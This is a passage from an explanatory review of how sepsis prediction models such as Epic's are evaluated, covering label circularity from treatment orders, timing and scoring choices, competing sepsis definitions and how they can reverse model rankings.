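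Tuttle and colleagues' study of Epic's second model shows how exclusions can change sensitivity. In their three hospitals, 72% of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival. They excluded another 119 stays because the model's first score came at the moment of onset. Counting these stays as missed would lower the sensitivity from 62% to 56%. Although 62% fairly describes the model's ability to predict sepsis, 56% is closer to what a hospital would want to know before relying on alerts to find its septic patients.

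A time zero that follows the definition may still come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that gave six hours' warning of that onset would have alerted these clinicians about an hour after they wanted to begin treatment. Clinicians probably decide to treat sooner when reading a written case than when working on a busy ward, so the real gap may be smaller.

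### Labels built from treatment orders

When clinicians act before time zero, the model can use the record of their actions. This creates circularity with Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, because both identify infection from cultures and antibiotics. A model that uses those orders, or the tests that usually accompany them, can score well by detecting that a clinician already suspects an infection.

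Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, demonstrated an extreme case. They used Sepsis-3 to label about 400,000 measurement points from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany, then fitted simple, interpretable statistical models. A model with only one input, whether staff suspected an infection, explained 98% of the variation in the label. A model without that input, using the SOFA score, white cell count, cardiac output, sodium and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), explained 6%. When the infection input was added back, the other inputs stopped contributing.

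The result depends partly on the ward. Of the 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below two, so almost all infected observations in this unit also counted as septic. The SOFA half of the definition would matter more on a general ward, where many infected patients have healthy organs. The experiment also inferred patients' current status rather than predicting their future status.

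Hagmann and colleagues showed why such a model is fragile, using the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends only on bilirubin. A neural network with access to bilirubin predicted this score with 97% accuracy. When they withheld bilirubin during testing, the network predicted a score of zero for 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76%, about the share of cases whose true score was zero. The network failed without bilirubin because it had learned little beyond the rule that defines the label.

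Discarding all data recorded after time zero prevents the crudest form of circularity, but how well this works depends on how time zero is defined. If it is the first culture or antibiotic, no order that counts toward the label can come before it. If it is the SOFA rise, or whichever of the two events comes later, the culture and antibiotic orders may already have been in the record for hours. Cohen and colleagues limited this problem by giving their models demographic data, vital signs, laboratory results and admission details but not the orders. Even then, a model may learn from the fact that a clinician requested a particular test.

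Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how far Epic's first sepsis model depended on such information. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which met either the CDC's surveillance definition or SEP-1. They scored each stay by the model's highest prediction and repeated the calculation with different time cutoffs. The strictest cutoff was the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis, which could be for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

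| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the prevalence, so an alert identified septic patients about as well as choosing patients at random. The cutoff matters so much because one of these orders came before the sepsis criteria in 85% of the septic stays. About half the time, the first order was for lactate. Of the four types, blood cultures had the largest effect. The AUROC was 0.53 when only predictions made before the culture order counted, and 0.61 when only those made before the fluid order counted. This may be because doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis but give fluids for many reasons.

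Part of the fall occurs because the record contains less data early in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits but no orders. With the earlier cutoff, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is consistent with Epic's model depending on clinicians' decisions, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much of the fall is due to that dependence.

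*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), a smaller study of 8,206 hospital stays in Colorado, similarly found that the model reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff drew the first blood sample for lactate. Epic's training label may have contributed to this delay because it set sepsis onset at the time a clinician intervened. However, when Dutta and colleagues applied the same check to the second version of the model, they found little loss in performance before most treatment orders.

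Counting only predictions made before any order may be too strict. Clinicians sometimes order lactate as part of a general check, and an alert that then led them to diagnose sepsis would still be useful. Kamran and colleagues treat the orders as a stand-in for recognition because the record doesn't show which patients a clinician would otherwise have missed. But an alert could help those patients most. Tom Valley, an intensive care physician and co-author of the study, says in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis."

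Researchers can also avoid the circularity by collecting a different label. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019), attending physicians recorded daily, in an electronic questionnaire, whether each patient had sepsis. This label does not depend directly on SOFA thresholds or on pairing cultures with antibiotics, so a model can't reproduce it simply by applying the written rule. It still depends on what the physicians noticed, and a daily answer fixes time zero only to the nearest day.

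### One score per stay or one per prediction

A model that produces a score every 15 minutes makes 384 predictions in a four-day stay. Researchers must decide which of these predictions to count, and this decision can change the AUROC more than any choice of time zero that Cohen and colleagues compared.

Tuttle and colleagues scored Epic's second model in two ways on the same patients. The AUROC of 0.86 reported earlier came from one score per stay, the highest that counted under their timing rule. They then scored individual predictions each hour, taking the highest score of the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means false alerts rose from six to 24 for every true one. Hospitals often mute further alerts for a while after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute,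 the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted those that would have come closer to onset.

The loss is smaller in some other hospitals. For the same model in four US health systems, Wong and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, using a 12-hour horizon. Part of the difference may be due to how Tuttle and colleagues averaged their results. Pooling all the hours after arrival raises a model's AUROC if it gives higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour, which removes this advantage.

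Taking the highest score per stay creates a bias that depends on how long researchers watch each patient. Imagine a useless model that assigns a fresh random number every hour. If a septic patient has m scores before time zero and a patient without sepsis has n scores before discharge, all m + n numbers are equally likely to be the largest, so

chance that the septic patient has the higher maximum = m / (m + n)

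With equal numbers of scores, this is 0.5, as it should be for a useless model. If the septic patient has 24 scores and the other patient has 72, it is 0.25, and if the numbers are reversed, it is 0.75. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the effect is much weaker in practice, but it works in the same direction.

The bias can therefore raise or lower the AUROC. Most patients without sepsis in the data of Tuttle and colleagues left quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm and probably made it look better. In the data of Kamran and colleagues, by contrast, half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. Patients without sepsis who received none of the listed orders could accumulate scores until they went home. This may help explain why the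 AUROC fell below 0.5, and it suggests that 0.47 somewhat understates the model's performance. The bias cannot explain the whole drop, because the simple comparison model was subject to the same cutoffs and its AUROC fell less.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) examined these choices using one neural network, trained on a US intensive care database and applied without retraining to 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units in Berlin. Sepsis occurred in 10.3% of the stays. The researchers scored the model by a single prediction six hours before onset, by the highest score in the stay, and by every hourly prediction. In the hourly method, a prediction counted as positive if sepsis began within six hours.

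In Berlin, the hourly method gave an AUROC of 0.67, the highest score gave about the same, and the single prediction gave 0.61. On the US test data, the hourly AUROC was 0.84. Part of the difference between the countries may come from the label, because the Berlin records had no culture results and the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

A patient without sepsis has no time zero, so researchers must assign one. The simplest choice is the end of the stay. The alternative is *onset matching*, which pairs each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and sets time zero at the hour of the stay when the septic patient's sepsis began. The table shows how matching changed the AUROC.

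| Predictions counted | US test data | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| One, six hours before onset | −0.14 | almost no change |
| The highest in the stay | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Every hour | −0.06 | almost no change |

Without matching, the single prediction for a patient without sepsis comes shortly before discharge, when the patient is usually well. In the US data, 0.14 of the AUROC came from comparing people about to develop sepsis with people about to go home. Matching raised the AUROC for each patient's highest score because it removed the extra hours in which patients without sepsis could reach a high score by chance.

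The researchers prefer to count every hour without matching, because staff monitor patients continuously and do not know in advance who will become septic. This reasonably reflects how hospitals use the model, but the AUROC then includes many easy comparisons with patients who are nearly ready to leave, so it is useful to report the number of alarms too. With the threshold set to detect 80% of the positive hours, the model raised 0.55 alarms per hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, or about 13 a day. Muting repeat alarms for four hours reduced this to about three a day.

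Researchers have to make the same decisions before training a new model, because these decisions determine which examples it learns from. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, call them the *framing* of the problem. They applied four framings to 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital, 6.25% of them with sepsis under Sepsis-3, and trained five types of algorithm for each. The table gives the best result for each framing. Its last column divides the AUPRC by the share of positive examples (the AUPRC of a model that guesses at random).

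| When the model makes a prediction | Positive to negative examples | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC relative to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, 12 hours before onset | 1 to 15 | 0.906 | 0.466 | 7 times |
| Every six hours | 1 to 750 | 0.756 | 0.007 | 5 times |
| Every six hours once SOFA is above zero | 1 to 483 | 0.747 | 0.011 | 5 times |
| Whenever staff assess the patient's vital signs | 1 to 244 | 0.779 | 0.192 | 47 times |

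The first framing has the highest AUROC and AUPRC and the lowest calibration error, yet Lauritsen and colleagues consider it of little or no clinical use. To run the model 12 hours before sepsis starts, a hospital would have to know the onset time in advance. The researchers assigned patients without sepsis a random time in place of an onset time, and the resulting model associated a high blood oxygen level with a higher risk of sepsis, which is medically wrong.

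Most of the difference in AUPRC between the first two rows comes from their different shares of positive examples. Relative to random guessing, they perform similarly. The last framing stands out, probably in part because its vital signs were almost complete, whereas more than a third were missing in the other framings. The timing of assessments may also carry information, since clinicians presumably assess patients more often when they are worried about them.

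An earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of the Framing of Machine Learning Risk Prediction Models* (2021), used only XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. Across the four framings, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, while its average precision, another name for the AUPRC, ranged from 0.007 to 0.385. The AUROCs alone would have made the framings look nearly equivalent. In the later version, which used five algorithms, even the AUROC varied widely. The extra trees algorithm had the highest AUROC of the five for a single prediction, at 0.906, and the lowest for predictions every six hours, at 0.566. Because Lauritsen and colleagues retrained the models for each framing, these differences reflect both what the models learned and how the researchers scored them.

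Some recent papers report several measures that treat the same alert differently. *SepsisLens* (2026), which presents a new sepsis model, gives the AUROC and AUPRC for individual predictions, the share of septic stays with at least one alert before onset, the median warning time, and the false alarm rate, defined as the share of time steps with an alert in stays without sepsis. An alert 40 hours before onset counts as a successful detection of the stay and lengthens the warning time. In the AUROC, the high score counts against the model because it falls outside the six-hour window. The alert does not affect the false alarm rate, which covers only stays without sepsis.

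## What happens when one model is scored against several definitions

Cohen and colleagues retrained their models for each time zero, so their results reflect changes in both the models and the labels used to evaluate them. To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers have to keep one trained model's scores fixed and change only the evaluation label. The largest study of this kind used the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

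### Epic's second model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues trained the model on Sepsis-3, using about 250,000 adult encounters from early 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient in those hospitals. Staff did not see the scores, so alerts could not influence the labels. For each of the 198,494 encounters in the test, the researchers took the highest score before time zero, or before discharge if there was no sepsis, and compared it with three labels.

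Each label had its own time zero. For Sepsis-3 it was the first culture or antibiotic, and for SEP-1 it was when two signs of inflammation appeared with organ dysfunction. For the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), the researchers based it on cultures, antibiotics and organ dysfunction. The PPVs and warning times in the table are for the alert threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
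|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Prevalence | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC relative to guessing | 8 times | 13 times | 6 times |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before time zero | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Net benefit, divided by prevalence | higher than ASE | higher than ASE | lowest |

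The model scores best under SEP-1 on AUROC and warning time, and under Sepsis-3 on AUPRC, PPV and calibration. The paper's summary reports the highest performance for Sepsis-3, which is true of precision but not of AUROC.

AUROC and PPV disagree because the definitions differ in prevalence. The likelihood ratio of an alert is about 6.0 for SEP-1, 4.3 for Sepsis-3 and 3.1 for ASE. An alert is therefore stronger evidence of SEP-1 than of the other two, but SEP-1 is so rare that most alerts are still wrong. If SEP-1 were as common as Sepsis-3, the same likelihood ratio would give a PPV of about 15%, compared with 11.4% for Sepsis-3.

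The calibration errors probably reflect prevalence too. Dutta and colleagues divided the score by 100, treated it as a predicted risk, and measured the average gap between predicted and observed risk. If the score overstates the risk at every level, this gap equals the mean predicted risk minus the prevalence. Adding each prevalence back to its calibration error gives a mean predicted risk of about 0.08 under all three definitions. So the model may seem better calibrated for Sepsis-3 only because Sepsis-3 has the most cases. An average error of 0.05 is still large when only 2.9% of patients have the outcome.

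The model provided a net benefit only at low risk thresholds, where a false alarm is considered a minor harm. The alert breaks even when the risk threshold equals its PPV, so a clinician who accepts up to nine false alarms per true alert would keep the balanced alert threshold under Sepsis-3. Under SEP-1 or ASE, the same clinician would have to switch the alert off or raise its threshold.

Some of the difference in AUROC probably comes from when each definition sets time zero. The median time from arrival to time zero was 5.8 hours for SEP-1, 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 1.7 hours for ASE, the same order as the AUROCs. A later time zero gives the model more test results. SEP-1 also uses vital signs and laboratory values, which the model receives as inputs, while ASE depends on whether doctors continue antibiotics for four days, which the model cannot observe in the first two hours.

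### Patients who went home and patients who stayed

In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. Almost none of these patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to tell apart from those who did. The AUROCs change considerably when each group is scored separately.

| Patients | Encounters | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
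| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| In need of immediate care at triage | 1,245 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

When only patients admitted from the emergency department are scored, the ASE result falls the most, from 0.85 to 0.69. Only six of the 135,163 patients who went home met ASE, because of its antibiotic requirement, and the rest made up 69% of the ASE non-cases. If the model ranked ASE cases above the other non-cases about 69% of the time, it must have ranked them above the patients who went home about 92% of the time to reach 0.85 overall. The lower figure is more useful to a doctor deciding which admitted patients to examine again.

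The ranking of the definitions also changes between patient groups. Among patients who needed immediate care, Sepsis-3 and SEP-1 gave almost the same AUROC, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. For patients admitted from the emergency department, AUROC fell but AUPRC rose, from 0.24 to 0.26 for Sepsis-3 and from 0.11 to 0.15 for ASE, because sepsis was more common among them.

Performance also varied by location when Dutta and colleagues scored each prediction separately, checking whether Sepsis-3 began within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients already have abnormal results. This range of 0.14 across locations is wider than the 0.09 between the highest and lowest AUROCs across definitions for whole encounters.

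### Before the first lactate order

Kamran and colleagues found that the first version of Epic's sepsis model did no better than chance before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues repeated the check on the second version, keeping only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. The AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1 but did not fall for Sepsis-3 or ASE.

The result was different for lactate orders. When measured before the first order, the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The researchers conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with a 0.14 drop in AUROC.

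The rise in AUPRC suggests that sepsis was more common in this analysis, perhaps because it covered only patients for whom a doctor ordered lactate. Such patients are sicker and more alike. The AUROC of 0.75 is also the same as for patients admitted from the emergency department. The fall in AUROC may therefore come mostly from testing the model on different patients. Wong and colleagues found much smaller effects in four other health systems. When patients with sepsis had a lactate order before time zero, they moved time zero to the first such order, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.02 in any system.

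### The record of Epic's first model

Researchers have been evaluating Epic's first model since 2019, often with different definitions of sepsis. The five-hospital Colorado study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, counted any stay with a diagnosis code for sepsis, which gave a prevalence of 18%. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the 2021 Michigan study whose results differed so much from Epic's, used a rule based on SEP-1, which gave a prevalence of 7%. At an alert threshold of 6, the model found a third of those cases, with a PPV of 12%.

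Dutta and colleagues cite two more evaluations. Cull and colleagues (2023) used diagnosis codes, and Currey and Tarabichi (2025) used Sepsis-3 in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves patients with little or no insurance. Wong and colleagues kept the first model running in the background after their hospitals switched to the second, and scored both against Sepsis-3.

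| Evaluation of the first model | Definition | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2019 | Diagnosis codes | 0.73 |
| Michigan, 2021 | Rule based on SEP-1 | 0.63 |
| Cull and colleagues, 2023 | Diagnosis codes | 0.83 |
| Currey and Tarabichi, 2025 | Sepsis-3 | 0.77 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | Sepsis-3 | 0.65 to 0.84 |

Differences between hospitals and patients could account for the whole published spread in the first model's AUROC, so the table is weak evidence that diagnosis codes are easier to predict than SEP-1. In the last row, the model's AUROC under a single definition ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems, nearly as wide a range as the 0.63 to 0.83 in the other studies. In addition, the second model's AUROC was higher under SEP-1 than under the other two definitions.

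The methods differed too. Diagnosis codes do not record when sepsis began, so researchers who use them have no natural point to stop counting scores. Counting scores until discharge greatly raised the AUROC in the study by Kamran and colleagues, so this practice alone could make diagnosis codes look easy to predict.

The published Colorado AUROC of 0.73 may instead be too low. At the alert threshold, the model's sensitivity was 66% and its specificity, calculated from the published percentages, was about 81%. The average of the two is also 0.73, so the researchers seem to have calculated the AUROC from that threshold alone. Using the full range of scores would probably have given a higher value.

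*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. An estimated 99.7% of the variation between the studies' results (the heterogeneity index) reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic sepsis model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions.

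### The second model in four health systems

The second model performed better than the first in all four systems, but the differences between systems remained large. Wong and colleagues compared the systems by setting the alert threshold in each one so that the model found 60% of the cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
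| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

AUROC varied by 0.10 across health systems that used the same definition, and by 0.09 across definitions in the single system that Dutta and colleagues studied. AUROC was higher in the two systems where most cases began in the emergency department, which fits the pattern Dutta and colleagues found within their own hospitals.

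The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began in that period. This removed 10% of the septic stays at Emory but 30% in Michigan.

Studies that evaluated the second model against Sepsis-3 used slightly different versions of the definition. Wong and colleagues describe the original time window in reverse, accepting antibiotics from 72 hours before the culture to 24 hours after it, and required at least two doses. Tuttle and colleagues describe a rise of two points in quick SOFA instead of the full SOFA score. They also ran the model without training it on local data, so their AUROC of 0.86 is even harder to compare with the 0.89 that Dutta and colleagues obtained after local training.

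### Confirmed infection and confounding illness

Researchers can also keep the definition and change the patients, to see where both the label and the model are wrong. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, Chaganti, Singh and colleagues (2025) used records from 96,992 adults admitted through the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They gave a neural network each patient's age and sex, along with routine blood tests and vital signs from the first 24 hours.

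The researchers labeled the patients by both Sepsis-3 and ASE. Only 52% of the 10,175 Sepsis-3 cases also met ASE. Patients who met both definitions were more likely to have codes for infection and acute organ failure. Those who met only Sepsis-3 were more likely to have kidney, liver or clotting disorders, or bleeding. These conditions may have raised their SOFA scores, since the researchers assumed a normal baseline unless the record showed otherwise.

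Chaganti and colleagues then tested a model that combined both labels. They scored it only on patients whose two labels agreed, and repeated the calculation for several groups. The prevalences and likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from their published results.

| Patients | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 84% | 80% | 4.2 | 36% |
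| With a billing code for infection | 51% | 88% | 73% | 3.2 | 77% |
| With chronic or underlying kidney disease | 15% | 90% | 48% | 1.7 | 23% |
| With bleeding or a clotting disorder | 30% | 90% | 53% | 1.9 | 45% |
| With chronic or underlying liver disease | 16% | 84% | 70% | 2.8 | 35% |

The PPV reaches 77% among patients with an infection code because about 51% of them have sepsis. The likelihood ratio is lower in this group than among all patients, so an alert raises the odds of sepsis by a smaller factor. Infected patients without sepsis resemble septic patients more than the average emergency patient does.

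The model performs worse in patients with kidney disease. Sepsis was slightly more common in this group than overall, which would normally raise PPV, but PPV fell to 23% because more than half of the patients without sepsis triggered an alert. A hospital with a large kidney unit would see many more false alerts than expected from the overall specificity of 80%.

Two design choices probably make all these figures somewhat too favorable. First, the researchers excluded patients who did not meet the definition but had a sepsis code or a positive culture, and patients for whom the labels disagreed. Both groups contain doubtful cases that a hospital would still have to deal with. Second, the model used the median of each test over 24 hours, so some of its data were recorded after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis.

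### Stricter definitions can be harder to predict

*Clinical factors associated with CT-confirmed pneumonia in febrile patients* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 545 patients with fever who had a chest CT scan at a Shanghai hospital. Its model used age, sex, temperature and four blood measurements. The model did not separate patients better under a stricter outcome definition, even though strict definitions often select sicker patients, who should be easier to distinguish from the rest.

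Under the main definition, 210 patients had pneumonia on the scan, and the AUROC was 0.693. The stricter definition also required a cough, sputum, shortness of breath or low blood oxygen, which left 161 cases, and the AUROC fell to 0.668. The fall is small, and the new value is well within the original confidence interval of 0.645 to 0.736. The model's odds ratios also changed, so the researchers seem to have refitted it to the new label.

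The added requirement probably suited this clinic poorly. About 75% of patients had at least one of the three symptoms, whether or not they had pneumonia. Blood oxygen was missing for 60% of the patients, and the researchers counted a missing value as normal. The strict rule therefore reclassified 49 patients with pneumonia on the scan as non-cases, for reasons that had little to do with how ill they were.

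If those 49 patients are a random selection of the original cases, the formula for random label errors applies. They make up about 13% of the 383 non-cases under the strict rule, so the expected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.193 = 0.668. The exact match with the observed AUROC is partly luck in a study this size, but it suggests that the strict rule acted much like random mislabeling.

Changing the outcome definition can have a far larger effect outside infection. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (Wang, Jian and Wu, 2026) predicted poor pain control in 197 patients after abdominal surgery. The main outcome was a pain score of at least 4 out of 10 during activity at 24 hours, or any extra pain medication. The stricter outcome was the pain score alone.

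| | Pain score or extra medication | Pain score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 115 (58.4%) | 47 (23.9%) |
| AUROC of the boosted model | 0.799 | 0.566 |

The fall of 0.233 (confidence interval 0.127 to 0.346) is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few patients. Two other types of model did little better on the strict outcome, with AUROCs of 0.583 and 0.590. The rankings of the most important predictors under the two definitions were almost unrelated.

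Extra medication probably explains most of the fall. The models relied heavily on pain scores from four and eight hours after surgery. Patients with severe early pain are likely to receive more medication, which made them cases under the main definition. The medication may also have eased their pain by the 24-hour mark, which made them non-cases under the strict definition. Much of the models' apparent ability to predict poor pain control may therefore have come from predicting which patients staff would treat. Sepsis labels based on cultures and antibiotics have the same problem.

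Severe outcomes such as death can be easier or harder to predict than the usual outcome. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, a study of adults in primary care, found that a more restrictive SOFA calculation hardly changed the AUROC, which stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. But the main model's AUROC fell to 0.58 for a combined outcome of intensive care within 72 hours or death within 30 days. In a study of ambulance patients, death was the easiest outcome to predict.

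In *External validation of a prehospital risk score for critical illness*, Kievlan, Martin-Gill and colleagues (2016) applied an existing risk score to 42,550 patients whom ambulances had taken to hospitals in southwestern Pennsylvania. The score ranges from 0 to 8 points and is based on age, sex and first vital signs. They left its points unchanged while they varied the outcome.

| Outcome | AUROC |
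|---|---|
| Intensive care with a ventilator or vasopressor (main definition) | 0.73 |
| Death in the hospital | 0.77 |
| A ventilator or vasopressor in any unit | 0.72 |
| Billing codes for severe sepsis or long ventilation, or death in the hospital | 0.71 |

About 2% of the patients died and 4.5% met the main definition, so the rarer outcome gave the higher AUROC here. Narrowing the definition raises the AUROC when the patients who remain cases differ more from everyone else in the data that the model uses. Patients close to death often have abnormal vital signs in the ambulance, which would explain the AUROC of 0.77.

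### Does a model do best on the label it learned from?

In Kievlan and colleagues' results, the ambulance score had its lowest AUROC on the definition its original developers had used to build it, shown in the last row of the table. The differences between the definitions are small, but there is no sign of the advantage that developers often assume a model will have on its training label.

Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's second model on Sepsis-3, and its PPV and AUPRC were highest on that definition. But both measures favor the definition with the most cases, and the model's AUROC was 0.05 higher for SEP-1 than for Sepsis-3.

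A model trained on one outcome definition may score higher on another. Suppose two models are trained with the same data and method, one to predict Sepsis-3 and the other SEP-1. The SEP-1 model should usually score higher on SEP-1 than the Sepsis-3 model does, because it was trained to rank patients by that risk. But the Sepsis-3 model may still score higher on SEP-1 than on Sepsis-3, since SEP-1 cases may be easier to recognize.

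Refitting a model to the definition it is scored against can bring little improvement. Kievlan and colleagues recalculated the points of the ambulance score to fit their main definition, and the AUROC stayed at 0.73. The new points were whole numbers for the same few variables, which left little room for improvement. In the pneumonia and pain studies, the AUROC fell under the strict definition even though the researchers appear to have refitted their models to it.

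Chaganti and colleagues trained one model on Sepsis-3 and another on ASE. On the patients for whom both labels agreed, the AUROCs were 0.880 and 0.881. Testing on these patients doesn't favor either model's training label, but it excludes the patients for whom the choice of label should matter most.

The models did differ among patients with kidney disease. The model trained on Sepsis-3 raised an alert for 54% of those without sepsis, compared with 40% for the model trained on ASE, but the ASE model found fewer of the cases (84% against 90%). Creatinine was among the three most important inputs for the Sepsis-3 model but not for the ASE model. The likely reason is that the Sepsis-3 label counted some patients with long-standing kidney disease as septic, and the model learned to do the same.

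A full test would require training a model on each definition and scoring every model against every definition on the same patients. Dutta and colleagues had only the version trained on Sepsis-3, so their study cannot show whether a version trained on SEP-1 would have exceeded 0.94 on SEP-1 cases.

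## When the choice of definition changes which model ranks first

Suppose a second developer offers the invented hospital a model B. Like model A, it raises an alert for 1,260 patients, but it distributes the alerts differently.

| Patient group | Patients | Alerts from model A | Alerts from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cases | 200 | 160 | 170 |
| Cases only under the broad definition | 300 | 150 | 90 |
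| Neither | 9,500 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,260 | 1,260 |

Model B finds ten more strict cases than model A, but model A flags 60 more of the 300 disputed patients in the second row.

| Measure | A, strict label | B, strict label | A, broad label | B, broad label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 85% | 62% | 52% |
| PPV | 12.7% | 13.5% | 24.6% | 20.6% |
| AUROC, from this one threshold | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
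| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.0038 | 0.0049 | 0.0204 | 0.0149 |

Model B ranks above model A on every measure under the strict label and below it on every measure under the broad one. Such a *rank reversal* can happen even if neither developer made a mistake.

Both models raise the same number of alerts, so the ranking depends only on how many alerts fall on cases. Under the strict label, B leads by ten. Under the broad label, the disputed patients also count as cases, and A flagged 60 more of them than B, so A leads by 50. If B had flagged 150 disputed patients, as A did, and 940 of the patients who meet neither definition, it would have led by ten under both labels. Two such models can swap places only if they flag different numbers of disputed patients and the difference exceeds the other model's lead on the undisputed cases. The number of disputed patients also matters. If the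 broad definition had added only 40 patients, flagged in the same proportions, A would have gained eight cases on B and still had the lower sensitivity. The label-error formula implies that label errors unrelated to the scores cannot reverse a ranking by AUROC.

The hospital can choose between the models by deciding how much an alert for a disputed patient is worth. At the 10% threshold, model A has the higher net benefit if such an alert is worth more than about 7% of an alert for a strict case. Few clinicians would value an alert for a moderately ill patient at less than that.

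Chaganti and colleagues' two models are one such pair. Their AUROCs were almost equal, but they flagged people with kidney disease at different rates.

### Recorded diagnoses and measured disease

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal in real patients, using a label that does not depend on clinicians' decisions. UK Biobank, a research project that enrolled about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, tested participants' blood whether or not a doctor had a reason to. The researchers took the 186,449 participants with at least a year of earlier general practice records and checked whether those records showed the conditions that the blood tests revealed.

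| Condition | Blood result that counts | People with that result | No record of the condition at enrollment | Of those, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, of at least 48 mmol/mol | 6,663 | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | Two separate estimates of filtration rate, both below 60 | 1,967 | 32% | 55% |
| Anemia | Hemoglobin below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men | 7,600 | 62% | 31% |

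Using only information from before enrollment, such as age and recent contact with a doctor, the researchers could predict which people with a diabetes-range result already had a recorded diagnosis. The share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted chance of having one to 98% in the tenth with the highest. A model trained on recorded diagnoses can learn the same pattern and so favor the kind of patient doctors already diagnose.

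To measure the cost, Jeong and colleagues trained boosted trees and logistic regression on four labels:

- *recorded*: the person already had a diagnosis or a relevant prescription on file
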